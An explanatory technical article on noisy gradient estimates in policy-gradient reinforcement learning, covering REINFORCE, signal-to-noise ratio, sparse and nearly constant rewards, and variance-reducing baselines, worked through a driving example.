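# Reward design and noisy gradients in reinforcement learning: baselines, control frequency and reward shaping

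## Returns, policies and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided only by a number called the reward. Nobody has to supply the right decision for each situation. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the designer only has to be able to rate solutions, not find them, so the designer's skill doesn't limit the result. In 2016 a reinforcement learning program surpassed the best human Go player.

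Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust the parameters, the numbers that determine how a controller behaves. The algorithm runs the controller for a while, estimates from the rewards which small change in the parameters would raise the expected total, makes that change and repeats the process. The dominant approach of the 1990s was to learn how good each action is and then take the one with the highest estimate. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues observed in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999) that, with this approach, an arbitrarily small change in an estimate can change which action the controller takes, whereas a small change in a policy's parameters changes behaviour only a little. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy gradient is easy to write down but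 hard to estimate with low variance.

### The basic terms

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study cooperative driving in *Hybrid Differential Reward*. Ten times a second, a car's controller chooses whether to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. They report that after a tenth of a second, a car that accelerated at 1 m/s² is 0.005 metres ahead of one that held its speed.

The *state* s is the information available to the controller at one moment, here the car's position, lane and speed and the gaps to the vehicles around it. The *action* a is what the controller chooses to do. The *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and its parameters θ are usually the weights of a neural network. These policies are deliberately random, because a controller that always held its speed would never produce the trials needed to learn that accelerating was better.

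After each action the car arrives in a new state and the controller receives a *reward*, rₜ at step t. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), like most writing on the subject, usually assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance. One run from start to finish is a *trial*, its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory* τ, and the sum of its rewards is the *return* R(τ). Later rewards often count for less, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away is multiplied by about 0.37. The formulas below omit the discount (γ = 1) for brevity, which does not affect the argument.

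The other terms concern expectations, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the car travels at 18 m/s where the maximum is 20, the reward at each step is the speed divided by the maximum, and a trial lasts ten seconds, or 100 decisions. Holding the speed throughout gives a reward of 0.9 at each step and a return of 90. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for the first tenth of a second and then holding the new speed gives a reward of 0.905 at each step and a return of 90.5. Suppose also that the policy chooses each option with probability 1/2 at the first step and holds the speed afterwards.

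The *reward-to-go* is the part of the return that the car earns from a given step onward. The *value function* V(s) is the expected reward-to-go from state s under the current policy, which is 90.25 at the start of the trial. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same expectation given that the next action is a, which is 90.5 for accelerating and 90 for holding. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is +0.25 for accelerating and −0.25 for holding. Only the advantages matter for this decision, because the other 90 points are the same whichever action the car takes.

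A learner does not initially know V or Q. A *critic* is a learned value function that an algorithm uses in place of some or all of the rewards it would otherwise have to sample.

### The REINFORCE estimator

The basic estimator of the policy gradient is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived for networks whose units produce their output at random. The derivation takes a few lines. Write J(θ) for the expected return, a sum over all possible trajectories of probability times return:

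J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

Changing θ changes the probabilities and leaves the return of any given trajectory alone, so the gradient is Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ). In that form nobody can estimate it by driving, because it is not an average over trials. The identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns it into one:

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) R(τ) = E[ ∇log P(τ) · R(τ) ]

Now P(τ) is a product of the probability of the starting state, the probability of each action under the policy, and the probability of each next state given what came before. The logarithm makes this a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. The physics of the car drops out:

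∇J(θ) = E[ ( Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) · R(τ) ]

The quantity ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the *score*. It points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. To use the formula, we run a batch of trials, multiply the sum of the scores in each trial by that trial's return, and average the results. This requires no model of the engine, the road or the other drivers.

REINFORCE is an acronym for Williams's update rule, which changes each parameter by the product of a nonnegative factor, an "offset reinforcement" and a "characteristic eligibility". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, calls these the learning rate, the return minus a baseline, and the score. Williams proved that if every parameter has the same learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the true gradient, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

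### Why an action needs only the rewards that follow it

The formula above multiplies every score by the whole return, including rewards from before the action. A decision to brake in the ninth second therefore gets some of the credit for good progress in the first eight. Williams reported that the version for whole trials, with one reward at the end, was especially slow in simulation. He found this unsurprising because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps. He saw a better method for cases where rewards arrive at every step, but only sketched it.

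The past rewards can go, and the reason is short. Take a reward rₖ from a step k earlier than t. Given everything that happened before the controller drew aₜ, rₖ is a fixed number, so its contribution is on average

E[ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · rₖ | past ] = rₖ Σ π(a | sₜ) ∇log π(a | sₜ) = rₖ ∇Σ π(a | sₜ) = rₖ ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over the actions. Their probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is, and the gradient of a constant is zero. What remains pairs each score with the reward-to-go Gₜ, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the trial:

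∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ ]

Lecturers tend to justify this step with the word "causality". Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, spells out the identity behind the word and adds a second derivation in which past rewards never appear. Each reward rₖ depends only on the trajectory up to step k, so when the logarithm identity is applied to each expected reward separately, rₖ multiplies only the scores of steps 1 to k. After summing over all rewards and grouping the terms by score, each score is multiplied only by the rewards from its own step onward. Both derivations give the same estimator, which has the same average as the full-return version but less variance. In the car example, the score of a decision made with one second left is multiplied by about 9 instead of about 90.

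The policy gradient theorem of Sutton and colleagues gives the same gradient as an average over states of Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a), with the sum again over actions. Q includes only expected future rewards, so there are no past rewards to remove, and Gₜ is a one-sample estimate of Q. Changing the policy changes which states the car visits, but the formula doesn't contain the derivative of the state distribution, so ordinary trials are enough to estimate the gradient.

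### Why an unbiased estimate can still be useless

In the earlier coin toss between accelerating and holding, a single parameter θ can set the probability of accelerating through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score is then 1 − p after accelerating and −p after holding. At p = ½, a trial in which the car accelerates gives the gradient estimate ½ × 90.5 = 45.25, and a trial in which it holds gives −½ × 90 = −45. The average of the two, 0.125, is exactly the true gradient, but each single-trial estimate is off by about 45.

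Averaging over a batch of trials helps, but slowly. Over 99 trials, the estimate is positive if the car accelerated in 50 or more of them and negative otherwise. Either sign is equally likely, so the batch provides almost no information about driving. The typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. Reducing it to the size of the gradient takes about 130,000 trials, or fifteen days of driving at ten seconds per trial, for a single decision.

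The only randomness in this example is the coin flip that chooses the action. Han and colleagues describe the small differences between actions as drowning in environmental noise, and real traffic would certainly add some. But even without it, the random choice of action, multiplied by a large return, is enough to swamp the estimate.

Learning can also go wrong when all returns are positive, as they are here, because every trial then makes the action taken more probable, whether it was good or bad. Williams compared the simplest algorithm of this type to a random walk with a slight drift between two absorbing barriers. The expected movement is always towards the better action, but the walk can still end at the wrong barrier, where the policy is deterministic and learning stops.

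Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, computed the noise in the REINFORCE gradient estimate exactly for several simple control systems and found that it typically grows relative to the true gradient as the policy approaches the optimum. The statement in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) that high variance "can lead to slow learning" therefore somewhat understates the problem. Sutton and colleagues made a stronger claim in 1999. They wrote that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods that use a value function, so they considered a learned value function essential for rapid learning.

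### Three kinds of reward

How the estimate fails depends on the reward. A *sparse* reward is zero, or constant, except at rare events. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) gives the standard example, in which the reward is 1 if the next state is in a set of goal states and 0 otherwise. For the car, the goal might be the lane for its exit. With a discount factor below 1, reaching the lane earlier gives a higher return. If the untrained policy finds the lane in one of every thousand trials on average, a batch of 100 trials contains no success about 90% of the time. Every score is then multiplied by zero, so the estimate is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change.

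A second way to specify the same task is to give a constant reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the goal, which ends the trial. The quickest route then has the largest return, even without a discount. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms and other robots this way in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They regard it as an extreme form of sparse reward, because the reward never changes and only the length of the trial distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. They count timeouts and resets as part of the same trial, so with a limit of 100 steps per attempt and a penalty of 20 for each reset, a robot that times out three times and then succeeds after 25 steps has a return of −385. If an algorithm instead treats each timeout as a separate trial, every failure has a return of −100, and a batch containing only failures yields −100 times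 the sum of the scores. This is a large update in a more or less random direction, whereas the 0-or-1 reward gave no update for such a batch.

The third kind is *dense but nearly constant*. The controller gets a reward at every step, but the reward hardly depends on its actions. An example is the speed divided by the maximum speed in the car example. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (Han, Zhang and Meng, 2025) describes a common reward for traffic that combines this ratio with terms for completed turns, collisions and frequent lane changes. This reward averages the ratio over all vehicles in the scene, which further shrinks the effect of one car's actions. With 20 vehicles, the 0.005 per step that one car gains by accelerating becomes 0.00025.

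Not all dense rewards are this flat. For comparison, Vasan and colleagues used a reward that changes with every movement, equal to minus the distance between a robot arm's fingertip and its target.

Two remedies change the number that multiplies the score. A *baseline* is a quantity that doesn't depend on the current action, which the algorithm subtracts from the return to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average. A *shaping term* is added to the reward itself and is meant to guide learning, for instance a bonus for getting closer to the exit lane. The two can look similar when the reward is nearly constant. Telling them apart requires examining where the noise in the estimate comes from, what removes it, and whether removing it takes extra trials, introduces bias, or teaches the car to do the wrong thing.

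## What the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate measures

In the coin toss between accelerating and holding, the true gradient was 0.125 and every single-trial estimate missed it by about 45. Neither number alone shows how hard the task is, because doubling all the rewards would double both. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares them. Write ĝ for the gradient estimate and E[ĝ] for its average, which is the true gradient when the estimator is unbiased. Then

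SNR = ‖E[ĝ]‖² / Var(ĝ), with Var(ĝ) = E[ ‖ĝ − E[ĝ]‖² ]

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so with several parameters Var(ĝ) is the sum of the components' variances. The coin toss has an SNR of (0.125/45.125)², or about 1/130,000 per trial. Some authors use the inverse, which they call the noise-to-signal ratio or the noise scale.

Multiplying every reward by a constant k multiplies every gradient estimate by k, so the numerator and denominator of the SNR both grow by a factor of k² and the SNR stays the same. Small rewards are therefore not a problem in themselves, since a larger learning rate makes up for them. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that popular optimizers such as AdamW already take steps whose size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Reward scale does matter when the objective includes another term, such as a bonus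 for keeping the policy random. Adding a constant to every reward, unlike multiplying by one, can change the SNR by a factor of thousands.

Averaging B independent trials doesn't change the mean of the estimate but divides its variance by B, so it multiplies the SNR by B. In the coin-toss example, averaging 130,000 trials raises the SNR to 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, instead defines the SNR as the length of the gradient divided by the standard deviation, without squaring, so averaging B trials multiplies it by only √B.

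An SNR of 1 has a practical meaning, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out. They asked how much a single update can improve the objective if the learner picks the best possible step size. A noisy gradient points the right way on average, but the noise also carries the parameters sideways, where the curvature of the objective makes things worse, so the best step is shorter. If the curvature is the same in all directions, the expected improvement is

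(improvement with the exact gradient) / (1 + 1/SNR)

where the SNR is that of the whole batch. At an SNR of 1 the update achieves half of what the exact gradient would. Far below 1, progress is proportional to the number of trials, and far above 1 further trials add almost nothing. A batch of 99 coin tosses has an SNR of 0.00076, so it achieves less than a thousandth of the possible improvement. McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", but in eight tasks, including Atari games and the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude.

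Wei and colleagues instead measure how closely the estimate's direction matches that of the true gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them. For an unbiased estimator, this cosine is on average about 1/√(1 + 1/SNR), or 0.71 at an SNR of 1. On two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot), they tested a version of the formula that also allows for bias, using about two million trials to get a reference gradient. The median error in the predicted cosine was 0.015 for Pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah.

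### Power along the gradient and across it

In 2008, Roberts and Tedrake, in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, defined the ratio differently. They split each update into a part parallel to the true gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and divided the expected squared length of the parallel part by that of the perpendicular part. They applied this to weight perturbation, an algorithm that adds a small random vector z to the controller's N parameters w, runs a trial and compares the resulting cost J with the cost before the change:

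Δw = −η [J(w + z) − J(w)] z

Here η is the learning rate. The parameters move towards z if the cost fell and away from it if the cost rose. When z is Gaussian, this is a form of REINFORCE in which the "action" is a whole set of parameters, chosen once per trial.

The ratio takes only a few lines to work out. Choose the axes so that the gradient, of length g, lies along the first one, and let each component of z have standard deviation σ. For a small z the cost changes by g z₁, so the update is proportional to g z₁ z. Its component along the gradient is g z₁², with an expected square of 3g²σ⁴, because the fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3σ⁴. Each of the other N − 1 components is g z₁zᵢ, with an expected square of g²σ⁴. Hence

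SNR (along/across) = 3 / (N − 1)

With 100 parameters this is about 0.03. Tedrake (2009) compares the two definitions in *Model-free Policy Search*, a chapter of course notes, and finds that the variance definition gives 1/(N + 1) for the same algorithm. He considers the along/across form "probably a better definition", though harder to work with.

The two definitions come apart once the measured cost is noisy. Suppose the learner subtracts a baseline b instead of the exact J(w), and each measurement carries random noise with standard deviation σᵥ. Roberts and Tedrake's ratio becomes

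SNR (along/across) = (φ + 3) / ((N − 1)(φ + 1)), with φ = ((J(w) − b)² + σᵥ²) / (σ²g²)

The quantity φ compares the unwanted part of the measurement with the change in cost that the perturbation produces. As φ grows to infinity, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 1/(N − 1), the same value as for a pure random walk that does not use the cost. An algorithm that learns nothing therefore scores a third as much as one with perfect measurements. Its score stays above zero because the definition squares the parallel part, which discards the sign, so a step straight in the wrong direction counts as signal. Roberts and Tedrake knew this and considered it harmless except when the noise is very large, since without noise the update always lies within 90 degrees of the right direction.

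But very large noise is normal when rewards are nearly constant. Under the variance definition, the same calculation gives an SNR of 1/(N + 1 + Nφ), which goes to zero as φ grows. With ten parameters, raising φ from 0 to 100 reduces this SNR from 0.09 to 0.001, but reduces the along/across ratio only from 0.33 to 0.11. With a single parameter, as in the coin toss, the along/across ratio is infinite because there is no perpendicular direction, even though the estimate has the wrong sign half the time. From here on, SNR refers to the variance definition.

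Roberts and Tedrake also tested whether their SNR predicts learning. They ran weight perturbation for 100 updates on bowl-shaped cost functions with 2 to 10 parameters, averaging 15,000 runs. Both the SNR and the reduction in cost fell steadily as the number of parameters rose. In a two-parameter bowl five times steeper in one direction than in the other, shifting more of the random perturbation into the direction that raised the SNR also made the first update more effective. Performance improved much less than the SNR did, as expected if improvement levels off while the SNR can grow without limit. Using the SNR to choose perturbations also sped up learning for a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. The SNR is therefore a good guide to which of two estimators learns faster, but learning speed need not rise in proportion to it.

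### A sparse reward

In a task with K choices, such as a sequence of turns in a maze, the controller makes each choice independently and gets it right with probability q. The reward is 1 if all K choices are right and 0 otherwise, so a trial succeeds with probability p = qᴷ. As in the coin toss, one shared parameter sets q through the logistic function, so the score is 1 − q for a right choice and −q for a wrong one.

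A failed trial gives an estimate of exactly zero. A successful one always gives the same estimate, K(1 − q), since every choice in it was right. The estimate is therefore K(1 − q) with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives

E[ĝ] = K(1 − q) p, Var(ĝ) = K²(1 − q)² p(1 − p), SNR = p / (1 − p)

With q = 0.5 and K = 10, p is 1/1,024 and the SNR is 1/1,023 per trial. Reaching an SNR of 1 therefore takes a batch of 1,023 trials. Such a batch contains one success on average, but 37% of them contain none. Each further choice roughly halves the SNR, so with K = 20 it is about one in a million. The SNR stays the same if every choice has its own parameter, because a success still always produces the same vector.

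The controller's own random choices are the only source of noise in this task. Subtracting the average reward of 1/1,024 raises the SNR only from 1/1,023 to about 1/1,021. To raise it much further, the learner has to succeed more often or get some reward for partial success.

Shifting the reward by a constant can still lower the SNR. If the same task gives a reward of 0 for success and −1 for failure, the true gradient is unchanged, but 1,023 out of 1,024 trials now add a random term to the estimate, and the SNR falls to about 1/104,000. The constant penalty of −1 per step lowers the SNR in the same way when an algorithm treats timeouts as separate trials.

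### A nearly constant reward

Now let the controller choose a single number a, for instance how hard to press the accelerator. It draws a from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ, currently 0, and standard deviation σ. The reward is

r = c + βa + noise

where c is a constant that the controller gets whatever it does, β is the effect of the action, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation s. The score of a Gaussian action is (a − θ)/σ², here a/σ², so the estimate is ĝ = a(c + βa + noise)/σ². Its average is β, as it should be. Its variance is c²/σ² + 2β² + s²/σ², and so

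SNR = β²σ² / (c² + 2β²σ² + s²)

This is Roberts and Tedrake's setting with one parameter. Here c is the gap between the cost and the baseline, and s is the measurement noise. The table gives the SNR for β = 0.01 and σ = 1.

| Constant c | Noise s | SNR per trial | Trials needed for an SNR of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 10,002 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,102 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0098 | 102 |
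| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Each term in the denominator is a separate source of noise. The term c² comes from the *offset* c, the part of the return that the action does not affect. The offset carries no information about the action, but it adds noise because the estimator multiplies it by a random score. A baseline reduces this term. In the top row of the table, the offset causes nearly all the noise, and removing it multiplies the SNR by 5,000.

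The offset also makes a reward shared by many vehicles hard to learn from. Averaging the speed over 20 cars divides the effect β of one car's action by 20 but leaves c about the same, so it lowers the SNR by a factor of about 400. If averaging also divided c by 20, the SNR in this formula, which omits environment noise, would not change.

The term 2β²σ² is *exploration* noise, which comes from trying random actions and remains even when every reward is perfectly informative. It grows in proportion to the signal, so with one parameter it caps the SNR at 0.5, and rescaling the reward can't change that. With N parameters the cap is 1/(N + 1), as Tedrake found. In the sparse task, exploration noise was the main difficulty because the informative action sequence was rare.

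The term s² is *environment* noise, such as the behaviour of other drivers or errors in measuring the reward. A constant baseline cannot reduce it. This noise makes a difference of a factor of 50 in the third row of the table, but in the second row the offset masks its effect. Once a learner removes the offset, the next largest source of noise may therefore determine how fast it learns.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for trials with many steps. If each observed reward contains independent noise with mean zero, the REINFORCE estimate stays unbiased, and the extra variance is at most a constant times the variance of the noise, divided by the number of trials. Many noisy but easily obtained rewards can therefore replace a few accurate ones. But if the error in the reward depends systematically on the state or the action, it generally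 shifts the average gradient, and running more trials will not correct the shift.

### When exploration shrinks

The formula for the nearly constant reward also predicts that the SNR falls as a policy becomes more certain. When σ is small, the SNR is roughly β²σ²/(c² + s²), so halving σ divides it by four. A smaller σ makes the actions more alike, so their rewards differ less, while the offset stays the same.

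Han and Yang showed that the same thing happens in control problems with a state that changes over time. Their main case is a linear system, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action. The reward penalises the squared distance from a target and the squared effort. The policy multiplies the state by a matrix K and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the starting states have standard deviation σ₀. For these systems they calculated the variance and the gradient of the REINFORCE estimate exactly, in closed form for one step and with a numerical procedure for several. The procedure also covers systems and policies described by polynomials, but computation grows so fast that they used horizons of only six and three steps.

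For one step, with σ much smaller than σ₀, the noise-to-signal ratio grows in proportion to σ₀²/σ². The score with respect to K is typically of size σ₀/σ, and the cost due to the starting state alone is of order σ₀². Their product has a variance of order σ₀⁶/σ², while the squared gradient is of order σ₀⁴. The starting state's cost thus adds noise as c does, but it varies from trial to trial, so subtracting a fixed number cannot remove it.

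This partly explains why the ratio of noise to signal typically grew near the optimum in their calculations. When effort has a cost, the best policy in these systems is deterministic, so successful learning drives σ towards zero. The gradient also shrinks near the optimum, so the signal falls as the noise rises. In 30-step trials on a double integrator, a standard model of a mass pushed by a force, exact gradient descent converged smoothly, but two algorithms that used sampled gradients began to oscillate near the best policy. McCandlish and colleagues likewise found that the noise scale rises during training in most of the kinds of machine learning they examined.

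But the pattern depends on the reward. In the sparse task with rewards of 1 and 0, the SNR is p/(1 − p), which rises as the controller improves. At q = 0.99 it is about 9.5 per trial, because nearly every trial succeeds and yields the same estimate. With rewards of 0 and −1, the SNR at the same q is 0.1, and it approaches zero as the controller approaches perfection.

Noise can also destroy a policy that was already good. Han and Yang trained a controller for a system with a quadratic term, using batches of 64 trials and a high learning rate. Near the optimum, one inaccurate gradient step sharply reduced σ, the noise-to-signal ratio rose sharply, and the policy collapsed. A larger batch delayed the collapse, and using the exact gradient prevented it. This is good evidence that sampling error caused the collapse, since using the exact gradient removed only that error.

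The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Han and Yang saw the noise-to-signal ratio and the performance fluctuate together when they trained neural-network policies on a pendulum and two simulated robots. They had to estimate the ratio from sampled trials, with a limit of one minute per update in the experiments on nonlinear dynamics. In a separate check against exact values, even estimates with a limit of ten minutes did not follow the trend. The fluctuations fit the theory, but they don't establish how large the ratio was.

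Han and Yang add that a baseline helps as exploration shrinks only if it is accurate enough. A baseline that exactly predicts the cost due to the state leaves a remainder that shrinks with σ, which cancels the growth of the score. But the noise still grows without bound if the baseline's error stays the same size while σ shrinks. A bonus for randomness gives σ a positive target, but noisy updates can still push σ far below it.

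### Longer trials and unrelated rewards

The length of a trial, or horizon, also affects the variance of the gradient estimate, and the size of the effect depends on whether the controller keeps the system stable. In Han and Yang's linear examples, the variance stayed bounded as the horizon grew if disturbances died out under the current policy. It grew roughly as a power of the horizon if they neither grew nor died out, and exponentially if they grew. An untrained controller that lets the car swerve more and more widely therefore drives poorly and also produces a worse estimate of how to improve its driving.

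Wei and colleagues derived a simpler bound for trials with a single final reward between 0 and 1. The estimate multiplies that reward by the sum of H scores, one per decision. The scores are uncorrelated, so if each has bounded variance, the variance of their sum grows at most in proportion to H. When they lengthened trials from 5 to 200 decisions, the measured noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. Their estimator had already subtracted the average reward of trials from the same starting state, so an offset common to those trials cannot explain the rise. Dividing the same ten seconds into more decisions also raises H, which is one way control frequency affects the noise.

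A long trial can also contain rewards that have nothing to do with the decision in question. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built tasks to isolate this effect. In one of them the agent can pick up a key, for which it gets no reward. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples, which do give rewards, and finally reaches a door that it can open only with the key. The apples don't depend on the key, so on average they add nothing to the gradient for picking it up. They do add to the variance. With a baseline that removes the average return,

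SNR ≈ ‖E[ĝ]‖² / ( Var(apple rewards) × C + Var(ĝ without apples) )

where ĝ is the estimate for the actions of the key phase and C is the variance of the sum of their scores. The apple rewards act like the environment noise s², even though the agent earns them through its own later actions. Reward-to-go does not remove them, since they come after the decision about the key.

For example, suppose the agent makes only one decision, whether to take the key, and takes it with probability ½. The door is worth 10 points, and the baseline equals the average return. Without apples, both outcomes give the same gradient estimate of 2.5, so there is no noise. If the apple rewards have a variance of 630, a value that Hung and colleagues used in a related task, the SNR is about 0.04. A real agent makes many decisions before it reaches the key, and each adds to C.

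The experiments are consistent with the formula. Agents without a special mechanism for long delays learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, and did steadily worse as the variance rose. In a related task, the agent had to look for a coloured square before the apple phase and recognise it afterwards. Agents with a discount factor close enough to 1 learned this when apples were worth nothing. At one point per apple, an agent with a discount factor of 0.998 learned more slowly. At five points per apple, where the variance was 630, none of the standard agents learned to look for the square.

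Stronger discounting would shrink the noise from the apples, but it would shrink the signal even more. The agents made 15 decisions per second, so a discount factor of 0.96, which Hung and colleagues also tried, multiplies a reward 30 seconds away by about 10⁻⁸. Their method instead uses the agent's memory to find the earlier moments that matter for a later reward and credits those moments directly. Agents trained this way learned both tasks, and in the key task the returns used for the first phase had nearly a hundred times less variance than the ordinary undiscounted returns.

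## Baselines and reward centering

A baseline b takes out the 90 points that cause nearly all the noise in the coin toss between accelerating and holding. The learner multiplies the score by G − b instead of by the return G. On average this changes nothing, for the same reason that past rewards could go: b does not depend on the action, and the score averages to zero in every state. Hence

E[ ∇log π(a | s) · b ] = b E[ ∇log π(a | s) ] = 0

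This holds separately at each step of a trial. The baseline can be a constant, a function of the state or the average return of other trials, as long as it does not depend on the action the controller draws. With b = 90.25, the mean return, a trial in which the car accelerates gives a gradient estimate of ½ × 0.25 = 0.125, and a trial in which it holds gives −½ × (−0.25) = 0.125. Both equal the true gradient, so one trial is enough, whereas reaching an SNR of 1 without the baseline took 130,000 trials.

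The proof fails if the learner fits the baseline to the same trials it then uses for the gradient. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a flexible enough network can reproduce every return in the batch, which leaves nothing to learn from. A plain average over N trials does much less harm, because including each trial's own return only multiplies the expected gradient by (N − 1)/N.

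Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that it also fails when the trials come from an older policy and the learner corrects for this only approximately. Suppose the older policy accelerated with probability 0.2 and the current one does so with probability 0.5. Weighting each trial by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, 2.5 for accelerating and 0.625 for holding, makes the estimate unbiased. To reduce variance, many algorithms clip these ratios, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2. The weighted scores then no longer average to zero, and without a baseline the average estimate is −17.9 instead of 0.125, so the car learns to hold its speed. Subtracting 90.25 from the returns brings the average back to 0.11. Han and Hu instead subtract the mean weighted score from each weighted score, so that a constant in the reward doesn't affect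 the average estimate.

### The baseline with the least variance

The baseline drops out of the average but not out of the variance. For a single decision, write w for the squared length of the score. Then

Var(ĝ) = E[ (G − b)² w ] − ‖∇J‖²

The last term does not contain b. Expanding the first gives E[G²w] − 2b E[Gw] + b² E[w], a parabola in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

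b* = E[ G w ] / E[ w ]

Any baseline b other than the optimal b* adds (b − b*)² E[w] to the variance. The usual references for the formula are Peters and Schaal (2008) and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), who analysed baselines as control variates (quantities with a known mean that one subtracts from a noisy estimate).

The optimum b* is a weighted average of the returns in which actions with a larger score count for more. It differs from the ordinary mean by Cov(G, w)/E[w]. Dayan found in 1990 that with two actions, each action's return is weighted by the probability of the other action. The rarer action has the larger score, so an error in its return distorts the gradient estimate more. Suppose the car has learned to accelerate with probability 0.9. The mean return is then 90.45, but b* is 0.1 × 90.5 + 0.9 × 90 = 90.05.

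| Baseline | Estimate after accelerating | Estimate after holding | Trials needed for an SNR of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.05 | −81 | about 360,000 |
| Mean return, 90.45 | 0.005 | 0.405 | about 7 |
| Optimum, 90.05 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1 (no noise) |

The value function V(s) is the mean return from a state, so it differs from the best state baseline in the same way. It minimises variance only when the return and the squared score are uncorrelated, as in the earlier example of a Gaussian action with a linear reward, where the optimum is exactly the constant c. Otherwise it is a convenient substitute, used because the squared length of the score typically takes a lot of computation (*Shrinking the Variance*, 2025). Several texts, including *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), nevertheless call it the variance-minimising choice, while *Variance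 Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls it a heuristic with little formal justification. When the offset is large, though, it gives almost all of the benefit of the best baseline, as the table shows.

In long-running tasks, even the theoretical difference can vanish. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) analyzes a learner that subtracts one constant from every reward and multiplies the result by a discounted sum of the scores so far. It proves that the best constant approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. This happens because the size of a score is related only to the rewards of the next few steps, which make up a vanishing share of a long sum. Sutton had proposed the average reward as a baseline in 1984, and people widely believed in it without a proof. In a three-state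 test problem, with 300 gradient estimates for each setting, the best constant rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 to almost exactly the average at γ = 0.99.

### Noise that arrives after the action

A perfect state baseline removed all the variance in that example because the coin toss was the only source of randomness. If other drivers add noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to the return after the car has acted, the variance of the estimate at p = ½ with b = 90.25 is 25/4, and reaching an SNR of 1 takes 400 trials. No baseline that depends only on the state can do better, because the state does not yet include what the other drivers will do.

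Tucker and colleagues split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts, due to events after the action, the choice of action and the states the controller visits. A baseline affects only the part due to the choice of action. In their measurements on a simulated point mass with trials of 100 steps, subtracting the true value function sharply reduced that part, and the remainder was small compared with the variance from later events. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, later events were again the largest source of variance when the learner used sampled returns.

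Replacing the sampled return with an estimate that relies partly on a critic's predictions changed the result. This reduced the noise from later events, so the variance due to the action mattered again, and an ideal baseline would have removed much of it. The learned baselines left much more variance than the ideal ones, and about as much as using no further baseline. The return estimate already subtracts the critic's value prediction, so a second network that makes similar errors adds little. On these tasks, the accuracy of the value function was the main limitation.

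Few people have repeated such measurements. *Variance Reduction for Policy-Gradient Methods via Empirical Variance Minimization* (2022) described empirical studies of the estimator's variance as very rare and mostly confined to artificial problems. More recently, Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, paired each hard-to-collect trial with one from an inaccurate simulator that is easy to run. The simulated trial starts in the same state and draws closely related actions. The two trials unfold in partly the same way, so the simulated one predicts some of the noise that arrives after the action. Many more simulated trials supply the mean that the learner has to add back. When the simulator's physics was only mildly wrong, this method reduced the variance substantially below what a state-value baseline achieved. Some of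 the noise that a state baseline leaves can therefore be removed, but only with information that the state does not contain.

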